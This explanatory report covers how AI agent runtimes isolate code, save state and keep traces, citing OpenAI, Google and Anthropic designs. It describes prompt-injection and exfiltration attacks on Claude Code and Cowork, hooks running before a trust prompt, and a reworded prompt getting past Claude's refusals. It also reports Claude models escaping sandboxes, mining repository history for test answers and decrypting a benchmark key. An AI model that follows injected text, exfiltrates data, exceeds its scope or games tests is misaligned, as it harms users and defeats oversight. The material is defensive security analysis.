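# What sandboxing and durable execution do and do not contain in deployed AI agent runtimes

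## What an agent runtime is made of

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions go through tools, which may read a file, search the web or run a command. An agent runtime is the software that runs the agent. It calls the model, executes the tool calls, isolates the code that the agent writes, saves progress so that a run can resume after a crash, and records what happened. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come with a runtime. Other firms sell runtimes, or parts of them, to developers who build their own agents.

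The terminology for agent runtimes is unsettled. Restate's *What is an Agent Runtime?* (2026), published by a company that sells a runtime, uses "runtime" for the layer that manages an agent in production and "harness" for the program that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, divides much the same machinery into the harness and "compute", the place where commands run. In the broad sense, a runtime includes the harness (also called the agent loop), the sandbox, the saved state, the credentials and the traces. Each part prevents some harms but not others.

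### One task from request to pull request

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test in a software project. The agent has to read the repository (the project's files and their history), run the tests, change the code and open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it enters the main version. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) use almost the same task to argue that much of an agent's reliability comes from outside the model, where the surrounding software orders the steps, validates the outputs and handles failures.

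The work starts in the agent loop, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents as a short algorithm. The loop first builds a system prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, stored memory and the session history. This prompt, followed by the developer's request, starts a message list, *M*. The loop sends *M* to the model and appends the reply, *x*. If *x* is a tool call, such as a request to read a file, the loop parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to *M* and sends the longer list back to the model. It repeats this until the model signals that the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a maximum.

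The model therefore acts only through text. It produces a string that names a tool and its arguments, and the repository changes only when the runtime executes that string. Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system in which the model is an untrusted user and the runtime decides what that user may do. They examined four agents that run on a user's own machine and accept third-party add-ons. All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in the same message list and enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input.

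Running the tests executes the project's own code, the packages it depends on and whatever the agent has just written. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that such code can access the files, credentials and network of its environment. The runtime therefore puts it in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses code can reach. For cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic copies the repository to a virtual machine that it manages and sets the level of internet access before the agent starts work.

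The tests may take an hour, and the developer may not look at the result until the next morning. A server can restart in the meantime, so the runtime has to save state. OpenAI's development kit has three kinds of saved state. The run state holds the model's messages, the pending approvals and the position in the workflow. The session state lets a program reconnect to an existing sandbox. A snapshot copies the workspace files so that a fresh sandbox can start from them. Snapshots skip remote storage that the sandbox had mounted (made available as if it were a local folder), so a restored workspace uses the current contents of that storage, which may have changed since the snapshot was taken.

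Durable execution means saving each step's progress so that an interrupted run can resume instead of starting again. The record can include model replies, tool results, timers and human approvals. After a crash, some runtimes load a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state, and others replay a journal of completed steps. Either way, this avoids paying for the same model calls twice. Restate explains that a saved conversation is not enough because the runtime must also determine which operations finished and which it can safely retry. Side effects, which are changes outside the runtime such as a payment or a deletion, can still happen twice. If a crash comes after the agent posts a comment on the pull request but before the runtime records it, the resumed run can post the comment again.

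To push its changes and open the pull request, the agent needs the developer's rights on GitHub, the site that hosts the repository. Those rights usually come from a token, a secret string that anyone who has it can use. Anthropic keeps the token on its own servers, where a credential proxy adds it to requests from the virtual machine, so code in the sandbox can use the rights but cannot copy the token. OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of prompts, task files and generated documents, where the model or a later reader may see them.

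Throughout a run, the runtime writes a trace, a time-ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results. Engineers can use it to see which tool ran with which arguments, how the state changed, where a run is waiting and why it failed. OpenAI assigns tracing to the agent loop, which can run outside the sandbox to keep the trace away from code that the model directs. The trace needs protection wherever it is stored, because intermediate messages may contain sensitive data that the user never sees. Even a well-protected trace may not reveal an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that when hidden instructions have led an agent to send data out through a permitted service, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

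### What separates the agent's code from the host

Every program opens files, starts processes and sends network traffic by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls, and this determines what has to fail before code in the sandbox can reach the host, the machine the sandbox runs on.

A runtime could instead inspect each command before it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of its attack-testing team, explains that this is too weak for coding agents because a permitted command can start other programs that the approving application can neither see nor control. For example, a command that runs a project's tests can start any program, since tests can contain any code. Lists of forbidden commands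 also do badly in measurements. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes ShellSieve, a tool that uses a language model to propose ways around such lists and confirms them with a trial run. Of 1,709 lists collected from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

An operating-system process sandbox runs the agent's code on the host's own kernel, which refuses certain requests. macOS has a built-in mechanism called Seatbelt. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a process with a restricted view of the files, Landlock filters access to them, and seccomp filters system calls. According to Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, OpenAI's agent uses all three. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described only Landlock and seccomp, so OpenAI may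 have added bubblewrap since. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default and is typically confined to its workspace, the folder it is working in.

Code can escape a process sandbox through a single flaw in the host kernel if the sandbox's rules let it reach the flawed part. The developers of gVisor, a rival form of isolation, describe the sandboxed program as "only one system call away from host compromise". The rules are also hard to get right, because rules that suit every program leave most of the kernel exposed, and tight rules have to be tailored to each program.

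Some code in an agent runtime runs outside the sandbox even when nothing has failed. Claude Code's process sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic states that it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools follow separate permission rules. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other software through the Model Context Protocol) run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

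Containers, which most developers know through Docker, package a program with its own view of files and processes but share the host's kernel. Code can escape through a flaw in that kernel, a flaw in the container runtime (the program that starts containers), or a faulty configuration. Many agent sandboxes depend on a container runtime named runc, and Rashidi describes a vulnerability in it, CVE-2024-21626, which has since been patched. runc leaked a reference to a directory on the host, and a specially built container could use it to reach the host's files. A benchmark named SandboxEscapeBench deliberately plants misconfigurations, excessive privileges and kernel flaws in containers, and capable models have found and exploited them. A process sandbox can also be stricter than a container. According to Vaughan, Codex's process sandbox restricts file and network access more than a container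 does by default.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program in user space, the part of the system where applications run. It intercepts every system call from the sandbox and handles it with its own code, a rewriting of the Linux interface in the programming language Go. If a sandboxed process requests its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and the host kernel receives no call. Some requests do need the host, and for those the Sentry can make a small set of calls itself. An attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs inside the claude.ai chat service. The protection has gaps that its developers list openly: it does not stop attacks that read data through side effects of the processor's hardware, and a flaw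 in the software that starts containers could launch one without gVisor at all.

A virtual machine gives the sandboxed code its own kernel on simulated hardware. A hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, handles the few events that cross to the host. Full virtual machines include rented cloud servers and the one that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, starts on the user's computer. A microVM, such as Firecracker, is a small virtual machine started for one session or task. Full virtual machines and microVMs have the same kind of boundary: to get out, code that has taken over the guest kernel must also break the hypervisor or the host software that imitates disks, network cards and other devices.

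gVisor's introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, at a steep price in memory and starting time. The developers are more guarded in gVisor's *Security Model*. There they point out that code for imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that supporting programs on the host often run without a sandbox of their own. They have a competing product to defend, but the argument is sound: the strength of a virtual machine depends on how much host code it exposes, and the label alone does not reveal that.

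Every sandbox also has deliberate openings. The agent needs write access to the repository to repair the test, and that access lets it ruin the repository even inside the strongest virtual machine. A terminal also runs its start-up file automatically, and a coding agent loads hooks from its configuration, so a sandboxed process that can change either file may have its commands run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts work. NVIDIA's testers therefore treat it as mandatory to block writes outside the workspace and writes to agent configuration files wherever they are.

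### Egress allowlists

The network is the other deliberate opening in the sandbox. An egress allowlist is the list of network destinations that sandboxed code may contact. NVIDIA's testers also consider control of outgoing traffic mandatory, because an open connection lets an attacker steal secrets or operate the machine remotely.

A proxy, a program that relays traffic, usually enforces the list. Commands in Claude Code's process sandbox have no direct route to the network and must connect through a proxy, which checks the requested hostname against the list. A database program that ignores the proxy can't connect, even to a permitted host. If the hostname passes, the proxy looks up its addresses and refuses the connection if they are all local. Without this check, a harmless-looking name could lead to services on the user's machine. Name lookups can also leak data, because an attacker can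 put stolen text in the names. NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to designated servers.

For the pull-request task, the list would have to include GitHub and probably the registry that supplies the project's packages. But allowing a whole host is coarse, since the agent reads the repository from GitHub and an intruder could publish stolen code there. A finer policy checks each request. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, the proxy permits reads from GitHub's API and denies writes. If an agent tries to create a file through the API, the proxy blocks the request and logs the method, the target and the rule. This policy would stop an intruder from publishing through the API, but it would also stop the agent from opening its pull request. The task requires some outgoing network access, and Anthropic cautions that any sandbox with such access can still leak data that the agent can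 read.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers sort the dangers by where they start: with the user, with the model or with an outside attacker.

A user may intend harm or just be careless. A developer in a hurry might tell the agent to bypass a check that delays the pull request, or to run a destructive command the developer doesn't understand. A filter that flags departures from the user's wishes won't catch these instructions, because they come from the user the agent is supposed to obey, but limits on what the agent can reach still apply.

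A model can also take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. Its engineers do not expect more capable models to remove the problem, because such models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction. An agent can also exceed its task without leaving its sandbox, for example by repairing a test and then rewriting three neighbouring files. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and none of the access control papers in the survey addresses this behaviour.

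Outsiders can attack the runtime as they would any other software. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, had more than 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical, when Pirch and colleagues wrote about it in 2026. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party add-ons.

Attackers can also work through the model by prompt injection, hiding instructions in content an agent reads so that the model follows them. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the instructions in material the agent will come across, such as a repository, a pull request, the project's history or a tool's reply. NVIDIA's testers call this form the primary threat to coding agents. It works because the agent loop appends a file's contents to the same message list that holds the developer's request, so the model may treat a sentence in the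 file as an order. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of isolation between agent and tool, in which tool output goes from being data to being instructions.

Training and filters make such attacks less likely to work. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. Those rates are low for one developer with one repository but more worrying for a product with many users, where an attacker can keep trying.

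Rashidi draws a sharp contrast with the sandbox, arguing that an attacker who controls the model gains nothing if the execution layer refuses the action. This argument applies only to actions the layer refuses. An injected instruction to put a back door into the repaired code needs no more access than the legitimate repair, because both involve writing to the workspace, pushing the changes and opening a pull request. NVIDIA's guidance does not cover this kind of manipulated output and leaves it to the user, in this task the colleagues who review the pull request.

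### What each part promises

The sandbox, durable execution and the trace each promise something narrow. None of these promises says that an action is the right one.

| Part | Promise | In the pull-request task |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits reach: code can use only the files, processes and network addresses that the rules permit | A malicious test cannot read the developer's private folders if they lie outside the boundary, but it can damage the repository |
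| Durable execution | Limits lost work: an interrupted run resumes from recorded progress | A restart does not cost the agent an hour of finished tests, but a mistaken edit survives the restart too |
| Trace | Limits ignorance afterwards: a record shows which calls ran and what they returned | The developer can find the command that changed a file, but only after the change |

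## Separating the agent loop from the sandbox in two open-source runtimes

If the agent loop runs inside the sandbox, malicious code there can read the loop's keys, alter the trace and delete the saved state, as well as damage the workspace. OpenAI calls this arrangement convenient for prototypes but warns that it puts the loop and the code it directs behind the same boundary. OpenAI's Agents SDK, as updated in April 2026, can keep the loop outside the sandbox. Google's Agent Executor, released a month later, can isolate and restore every component of an agent, including the loop.

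### How the Agents SDK divides the work

The Agents SDK (software development kit) is a library that developers build into their own applications. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) introduced the 15 April update, which added built-in support for sandboxes. The developer's application runs the agent loop on infrastructure that the developer trusts, and keeps the approvals, the traces and the records needed to resume a run. The sandbox holds the workspace and executes the commands that the model requests.

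A manifest describes what a new workspace contains. For the pull-request task, the developer would list the repository to fetch, a file with the task description and a folder for the results. The manifest can also set environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) and attach remote storage, such as a folder on Amazon's S3 service. Its entries cannot use absolute paths or paths that lead outside the workspace. This rule controls where the SDK puts files, but the sandbox determines which files a running command can open.

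When the run begins, the SDK prepares the workspace. The loop then works as usual but sends the model's commands to the sandbox to run. By default, the agent can run shell commands and edit files, and the SDK shortens message histories that grow too long. The developer can also give the same agent ordinary tools, such as a function in the application that opens the pull request. That function runs outside the sandbox with the application's permissions.

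### Why the separation protects keys and progress

In its argument about credentials, OpenAI assumes that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft. The application needs a key to pay for model calls and a token to open the pull request. If the sandbox is a separate machine and neither credential enters it, generated code cannot read them from a local file or process there, even if it takes over the whole sandbox.

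OpenAI is right to claim only that the separation "helps" keep credentials away from generated code, because developers can still put credentials in the sandbox. For example, a developer may add the password for a private package registry to the manifest as an environment variable because the installation would fail without it. The SDK lets the developer mark the entry as ephemeral, which keeps it out of the saved workspace, but code can still read it while the sandbox runs. Code can also read a key from a secrets manager if the application copies that key into the sandbox.

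OpenAI's Agents API, a related service, has the same problem. OpenAI runs the loop, and developers can connect their own sandboxes. The program that connects a sandbox needs a key, and OpenAI acknowledges that agent-generated code can read it. When a key has to enter the sandbox, the remaining protection is to limit what the key can do. The only API action this key authorises is connecting environments.

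The separation also makes runs recoverable. If the loop and the workspace share one container, a crash can destroy the conversation, the pending approvals and the files together. If the loop runs outside the container, losing the container destroys only the workspace. The SDK can then start a new container, restore the workspace from a snapshot and continue from the last checkpoint.

Suppose the sandbox expires overnight while the pull request waits for the developer's approval. The application still holds the run state. In the morning, the SDK first uses a live sandbox session if the application supplies one. Otherwise, it tries the session recorded in the run state, then any session state the application saved separately. If it has none of these, it creates a new workspace, which can start from a snapshot.

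Because the conversation and the files are separate records, they may not match after a restore. If the agent edited a file after the last snapshot, the message list still contains the edit but the restored file does not. The model may then build on the missing edit unless it inspects the workspace first.

An application crash is different from losing a sandbox. In OpenAI's examples, the developer's own code saves the conversation and the sandbox session and reloads them later. If the application kept them only in memory, a workspace snapshot restores the files after a crash but not the run that produced them.

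OpenAI's third argument for the separation is scale, since one run can use several sandboxes and start each only when needed. Using several sandboxes can also improve containment. If one subagent (a helper agent that handles part of the task) reads pull requests from strangers, the application could give it its own sandbox, with no access to files in the other sandboxes.

### Google's Agent Executor

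*Introducing Agent Executor, Google's distributed Agent Runtime* (Dogan and Bao, 2026) describes a runtime that handles the recovery work OpenAI's examples leave to the application. Agent Executor, or AX, keeps an event log and takes snapshots for any "actor", which can be an agent, its loop, a tool, a sandbox or a skill (a package of instructions and scripts). It can therefore resume a run after an outage, or after a pause for human confirmation, without separate recovery code for each component. Developers can use their own agent loop or one from another vendor.

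The Agents SDK separates a trusted loop from an untrusted sandbox, whereas AX sandboxes individual components so that malicious activity in one cannot compromise the wider service. A catalogue entry, *Agent Executor (AX)*, lists controllers, skills, tools and agents among the isolated components. This isolation could matter for third-party tools, which might otherwise run beside the loop with the loop's permissions. However, Google lets developers choose their own computers and isolation boundaries, so the label "secure-by-design" does not establish how secure a particular installation is. Google's announcement also reports no attack tests.

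Three more functions deal with problems of long runs:

- **Reconnection.** A developer who closes a laptop during an hour of tests can reconnect later. AX sends the responses that the laptop missed, starting from the last one it received.
- **Consistent state.** Several components may try to update the same session at once. AX allows only a single writer, which reduces the risk that they corrupt the session's state.
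- **Branching.** AX can start a new path from any checkpoint. An agent could try two repairs from the same starting point and compare the test results without repeating the earlier work.

Branching is useful after a prompt injection. An engineer who finds the tool result that carried the hidden instructions can branch from an earlier checkpoint, which doesn't contain them. But AX would restore a later checkpoint just as accurately, including the hidden instructions. The event log helps with the search only if somebody suspects an attack.

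AX is an early preview. Techzine reports Google's warning that central parts of the design may still change and that later versions will probably be incompatible with the current one. OpenAI's design is further along; its guide used to label sandbox agents a beta feature but no longer does. AX has the broader recovery design, but the public evidence for it is mostly Google's own description.

### What still crosses the boundary

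The Agents SDK has to move files, commands and results between the two machines, even if the barrier between them is perfect, because an agent whose sandbox exchanged nothing with the outside would be useless.

| Direction | What crosses | How it can carry harm |
|---|---|---|
| Into the sandbox | Commands and file edits from the model | A misled model can destroy the workspace |
| Into the sandbox | Repositories, input files and skills | They can contain malicious code or hidden instructions |
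| Into the sandbox | Environment variables | Generated code can read any secrets in them |
| Out of the sandbox | Tool results | The loop adds them to the message list, where the model may treat them as orders |
| Out of the sandbox | Finished files and previews of running programs | People or other software open them outside |
| Out of the sandbox | Network traffic, where the provider permits it | It can carry stolen data |
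| Both ways | Mounted storage | Code can change files that other people and systems use |
| Both ways | Snapshots | A malicious file returns with the rest of the restored workspace |
| Both ways | Memory files | Text written in one run can influence a later one |

Changes to mounted storage outlast the sandbox, even though the storage looks like part of the disposable workspace. When a manifest includes a local folder as an input, the SDK copies its files into the workspace, whereas a mount gives the sandbox access to the original. Deleting the sandbox does not reverse a deletion in mounted storage, and neither does restoring a snapshot, because snapshots exclude mounts. The SDK can make mounts read-only, but the developer has to choose that setting. Docker warns that in its separate sandbox product, changes to a directly mounted workspace appear on the user's machine in real time.

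The SDK's memory feature can carry text from old runs into new ones. When a developer turns it on, the SDK condenses earlier conversations into files of lessons and preferences, then inserts a summary file into the model's context at the start of a later run. By default, the SDK stores these files in the sandbox's workspace. An injected instruction could therefore survive in a summary, and generated code with write access might edit the file directly. The risk persists only if the application keeps the memory folder between runs, which is the purpose of the feature. OpenAI offers a read-only mode, in which the agent uses existing memory but generates none after the run.

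Tool results are the most direct route from the sandbox back to the agent loop. Suppose a malicious test prints an error message that includes a false claim that project policy requires the agent to add a certain account as a maintainer. The sandbox returns the message as ordinary output. The model processes it outside the sandbox and may output a call to a GitHub tool that changes the project's members. If the application offers such a tool and its token has sufficient rights, the loop makes the change, even though the test never had access to the token or left its sandbox.

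Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Depending on the outer loop's tools, an attacker could also make it send a message, query a customer database or put private data into a web request. Separation prevents the attacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but during the run the attacker may still be able to use every right that the loop exercises at the model's request.

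Combining agents through the SDK can extend this reach. An outer agent can call a sandboxed agent as a tool, for instance to read a contributor's code and report on it. The report then enters the outer agent's message list as a tool result. If the outer agent can merge changes and the inner one can only read files, an instruction passed along in the report reaches an agent with more permissions. Separate sandboxes do not prevent this, because the outer agent still has to receive the report.

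Approvals can stop some of these actions because the loop handles them outside the sandbox, where generated code cannot grant them. They help only if the developer requires them for the dangerous tools and the approver sees the actual arguments. A prompt that says only "Open the pull request" may look harmless even when the request also changes the project's deployment settings. It is safer to leave out the membership tool and give the application a token that can open pull requests and do little else.

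### One interface, different isolation

The argument for separation holds only if the sandbox is actually separate from the environment where the agent loop runs. In the Agents SDK, this depends on the sandbox client, which connects the loop to an execution environment. Developers can usually switch clients without changing the agent or its manifest. The options include a local Unix client, Docker and seven hosted providers.

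OpenAI's launch example uses the local client, `UnixLocalSandboxClient`. The program creates a temporary folder with a small table of financial figures, copies the folder into a workspace and asks the agent to compare two years. OpenAI's current guide, *Sandbox clients*, recommends this client for fast development on macOS or Linux and advises moving to Docker or a hosted provider for stronger isolation. *OpenAI Agents SDK Sandboxes*, a vendor's comparison, describes the client as a process tree on the host machine with no container.

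Details in OpenAI's guide support that description. The local client connects to programs in the sandbox through 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. It can run a command under another user account only if the host can find that account and switch to it. The guide mentions no operating-system mechanism for confining commands, such as those Willison found in Codex. The client may contain a restriction that the guide omits, but developers have no documented guarantee of one.

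The client provides a temporary folder, a tidy starting point and automatic cleanup, which keep the agent's work organised but are not a security boundary. The launch example also tells the agent to answer using only the files in one folder, but this instruction doesn't block access to other files. This hardly matters with a harmless table. In the pull-request task, however, the agent loop and the sandbox would be separate only in the program's structure. A stranger's test would run on the same machine as the loop and, without further restrictions, could look for the loop's keys there.

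TanStack's *Providers*, the documentation for another framework with interchangeable sandboxes, is more direct, listing the isolation of its local-process option as "none (host)" and restricting that option to trusted or development use. OpenAI uses "sandbox" for both a local process and a remote virtual machine, so the name alone could mislead a developer who copies the launch example.

OpenAI's guide refers developers to each hosted provider's own documentation on isolation. Much of the public comparison is marketing or second-hand, so the table is best read as a list of claims to check. Vercel describes its own product, Modal describes itself and its competitor E2B, and Claw Times, an online publication, relays another site's analysis.

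| Provider | Reported isolation | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Blaxel | MicroVM built with Unikraft, according to *OpenAI Agents SDK Sandboxes* | Sandboxes persist and go on standby automatically |
| Cloudflare | Container, according to *OpenAI Agents SDK Sandboxes* | The workspace lasts as long as the container |
| Daytona | MicroVM, according to Claw Times; unconfirmed | Daytona deletes the sandbox when a session shuts down, unless the developer chooses to pause it |
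| E2B | Firecracker microVM, according to Modal | E2B's *OpenAI Agents SDK* offers full network access from inside the sandbox |
| Modal | gVisor, according to Claw Times | Modal can save files, single directories or memory |
| Runloop | OpenAI's guides name no method | The SDK can mount storage from five services |
| Vercel | Firecracker microVM, according to Vercel | The SDK offers no mounts of remote storage |

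If these reports are right, Modal would run a malicious program on a second kernel in user space, while E2B and Vercel would run it in a virtual machine. Cloudflare's isolation is harder to judge because a "container" may or may not run inside a virtual machine. Recovery guarantees also vary. A developer who expects to return to a Daytona workspace the next day has to arrange that before the session closes. Modal's memory snapshots could preserve running programs, whereas a copy of the workspace files cannot.

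Network access is another separate setting. Vercel promises that code in its microVM cannot reach the developer's own files, credentials or network, but this promise does not cover which internet sites the code can contact. OpenAI's newer hosted sandbox, which belongs to the Agents API and is not one of the seven, allows outgoing connections unless a template sets another policy. OpenAI also offers a restricted mode that allows connections only to a list of up to 100 exact hostnames, where subdomains and redirect destinations need their own entries.

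The shared interface has one safeguard against silent differences between clients. OpenAI's guide says that a client should fail early if it cannot enforce the manifest's settings for mounts or user identity. The manifest has no setting for the minimum strength of isolation, so this check does not catch a client that isolates weakly. One of OpenAI's own examples uses Docker when the environment variable `USE_DOCKER` has a value and the local Unix client otherwise. If a team deployed that code without setting the variable, the agent's commands would run on the host with no error message.

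## What Anthropic's three sandboxes stopped and what got through

OpenAI's interface leaves the choice of isolation to each developer. Anthropic chose a different kind of isolation for each of its own three agent products. In May 2026, it described the sandboxes behind the claude.ai chat service, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, along with several attacks that got past them.

The engineers divide an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and filters have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with every permission the agent receives. The engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier. A sandbox is meant to cap the damage, whatever the model does.

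### A different sandbox for each kind of user

In claude.ai, Claude mostly chats, but it can also write code and run it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. This suits a chat service because users have no commands to approve and the code cannot touch their computers. But Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's own files, which limits what it can do. The main danger is to Anthropic, which runs code for many customers on its servers and has to keep those customers apart. Most of the security work before launch therefore went into conventional matters such as network configuration and authentication between internal services.

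Claude Code needs the developer's files, command line and network to be of much use. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because developers can read shell commands and already install packages from strangers several times a week. Anthropic later added the process sandbox, built on Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux. Commands in that sandbox can read files and write to the workspace but have no network access by default.

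Cowork's users are office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge a command that searches a folder and deletes every match. To provide a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement, the first version of Cowork ran the agent in a full virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The user selects a workspace folder, which Cowork mounts in the virtual machine. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store.

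A virtual machine does not protect the mounted folder, so Cowork offers three ways to mount it: read-only, read-write, and read-write without permission to delete. Cowork must also follow any symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location, before it checks a path. Otherwise a link inside an approved folder could lead to a private one.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's original defence was to ask users for permission, which worked only if they considered each request. According to Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of the prompts. Within weeks of the launch, the engineers saw signs of approval fatigue, where users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

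Most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval, so the 93% approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the prompts are a weak defence against a rare harmful request, because someone who says yes 13 times out of 14 has little reason to expect the next request to be dangerous.

The process sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits can run without approval. This figure measures interruptions, not attacks stopped. The sandbox improves security by limiting file and network access, and perhaps also by leaving users fewer decisions to concentrate on. Anthropic open-sourced its code, so outsiders can inspect those limits.

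Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch for signs that the agent is going wrong instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts this will remain enough, because mistakes are harder to notice when commands become more complicated or several agents work at once.

Another response to fatigue is auto mode, in which a classifier model sorts commands into safe and risky and makes the approval decisions. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Because it misses the other 17% or so, Anthropic presents auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

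### Code that ran before the trust prompt

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the developer answered.

In the most direct case, a developer reviewing a pull request downloads a stranger's repository whose settings file defines a hook (an automatic command). Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, before it displayed the trust prompt, and executed the hook. The process sandbox offers no protection because it does not cover hooks.

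Anthropic does not identify the three reports, but two public advisories fit its description. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes the early execution to a bug in the trust prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) attributes it to a routine version check. Claude Code ran a command to find the version of Yarn, a package manager, and Yarn could execute code from the project's configuration before returning the version number.

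The damage could extend beyond the developer's machine. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), published for the security firm Check Point, reported that malicious project settings could also steal a user's Anthropic API key, the secret string that gives access to a customer's account.

Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads or executes the project's settings. The engineers advise other developers to treat opening a local project like a request from the internet, since a stranger may have written the files.

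In March 2026, OSV (2026), a database of open-source software vulnerabilities, listed a related flaw that could put a user into a permissive mode without showing the trust prompt. In May, NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, listed another. To check whether the user had already trusted a folder, Claude Code relied on a file in the repository without validating its contents. A malicious repository could therefore skip the prompt and run its hooks if the attacker knew or guessed the location of a folder the victim had already trusted. Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2.1.84.

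These later faults show that the order of events is only part of the problem. Waiting for the user's answer doesn't help if the project can influence whether the question appears. Even when the prompt works, a developer may accept it out of habit, and the hooks then run with full access.

### A harmful prompt from the user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by tricking an employee. The employee received what looked like an ordinary email from a colleague, asking for help with a task and supplying a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

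Single attacks succeeded far less often on the Gray Swan benchmark than in this test. The two tests differ, and 25 runs of one prompt don't show how Claude would respond to other prompts. But there is good reason to expect a large gap, because Anthropic's training and filters are designed to catch actions that depart from the user's wishes, and here the user had supplied the harmful instruction. Anthropic's engineers believe a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

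A permission prompt might not have helped either, since an employee who trusts the email has a reason to approve the steps in it. Limits on the environment do not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. A file rule can block access to the credentials, and an egress rule can block the upload.

By default, the process sandbox lets a command read the credentials but gives it no network connection through which to send them. A developer who also wants to prevent the command from reading them has to deny access to the credential files.

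After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, which meant the prompt could now reach them as an indirect injection. The team added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would alert them if an agent picked up the message.

### Files that left through an approved address

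Attackers could get files out of Cowork despite its egress allowlist. The list included api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork has to call the model. That address also accepts file uploads, and the API key in a request determines whose account receives the file.

In the attack that Anthropic describes, a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with that key. The egress proxy let the request through because the hostname was on its allowlist, so the files ended up in the attacker's account. Anthropic's engineers wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

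Anthropic does not name the outside researchers who reported this, but the account closely matches *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security firm PromptArmor two days after Cowork's launch in January 2026. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a document with hidden instructions. Cowork then sent a loan estimate containing personal data to the attacker's account without requesting approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in a separate test the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records through the same vulnerability.

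Anthropic knew about the opening before Cowork existed. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found it in claude.ai and reported it on 25 October 2025. According to his account, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later, it acknowledged that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

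Rehberger's attack copied a user's most recent chat into a file and uploaded it. Claude often refused, apparently because the API key in the instructions looked suspicious, but he eventually found a version that worked. gVisor kept the code away from Anthropic's servers and the user's computer, but it could not protect the chat, because Claude had legitimate access to it and the network rules permitted the upload. Users had little warning, since claude.ai labelled the network setting "Package managers only".

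Anthropic's engineers now recommend treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the listed server offers. They had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but in this case sandboxed code that was allowed to call the model could also upload files to any Anthropic account whose key it held.

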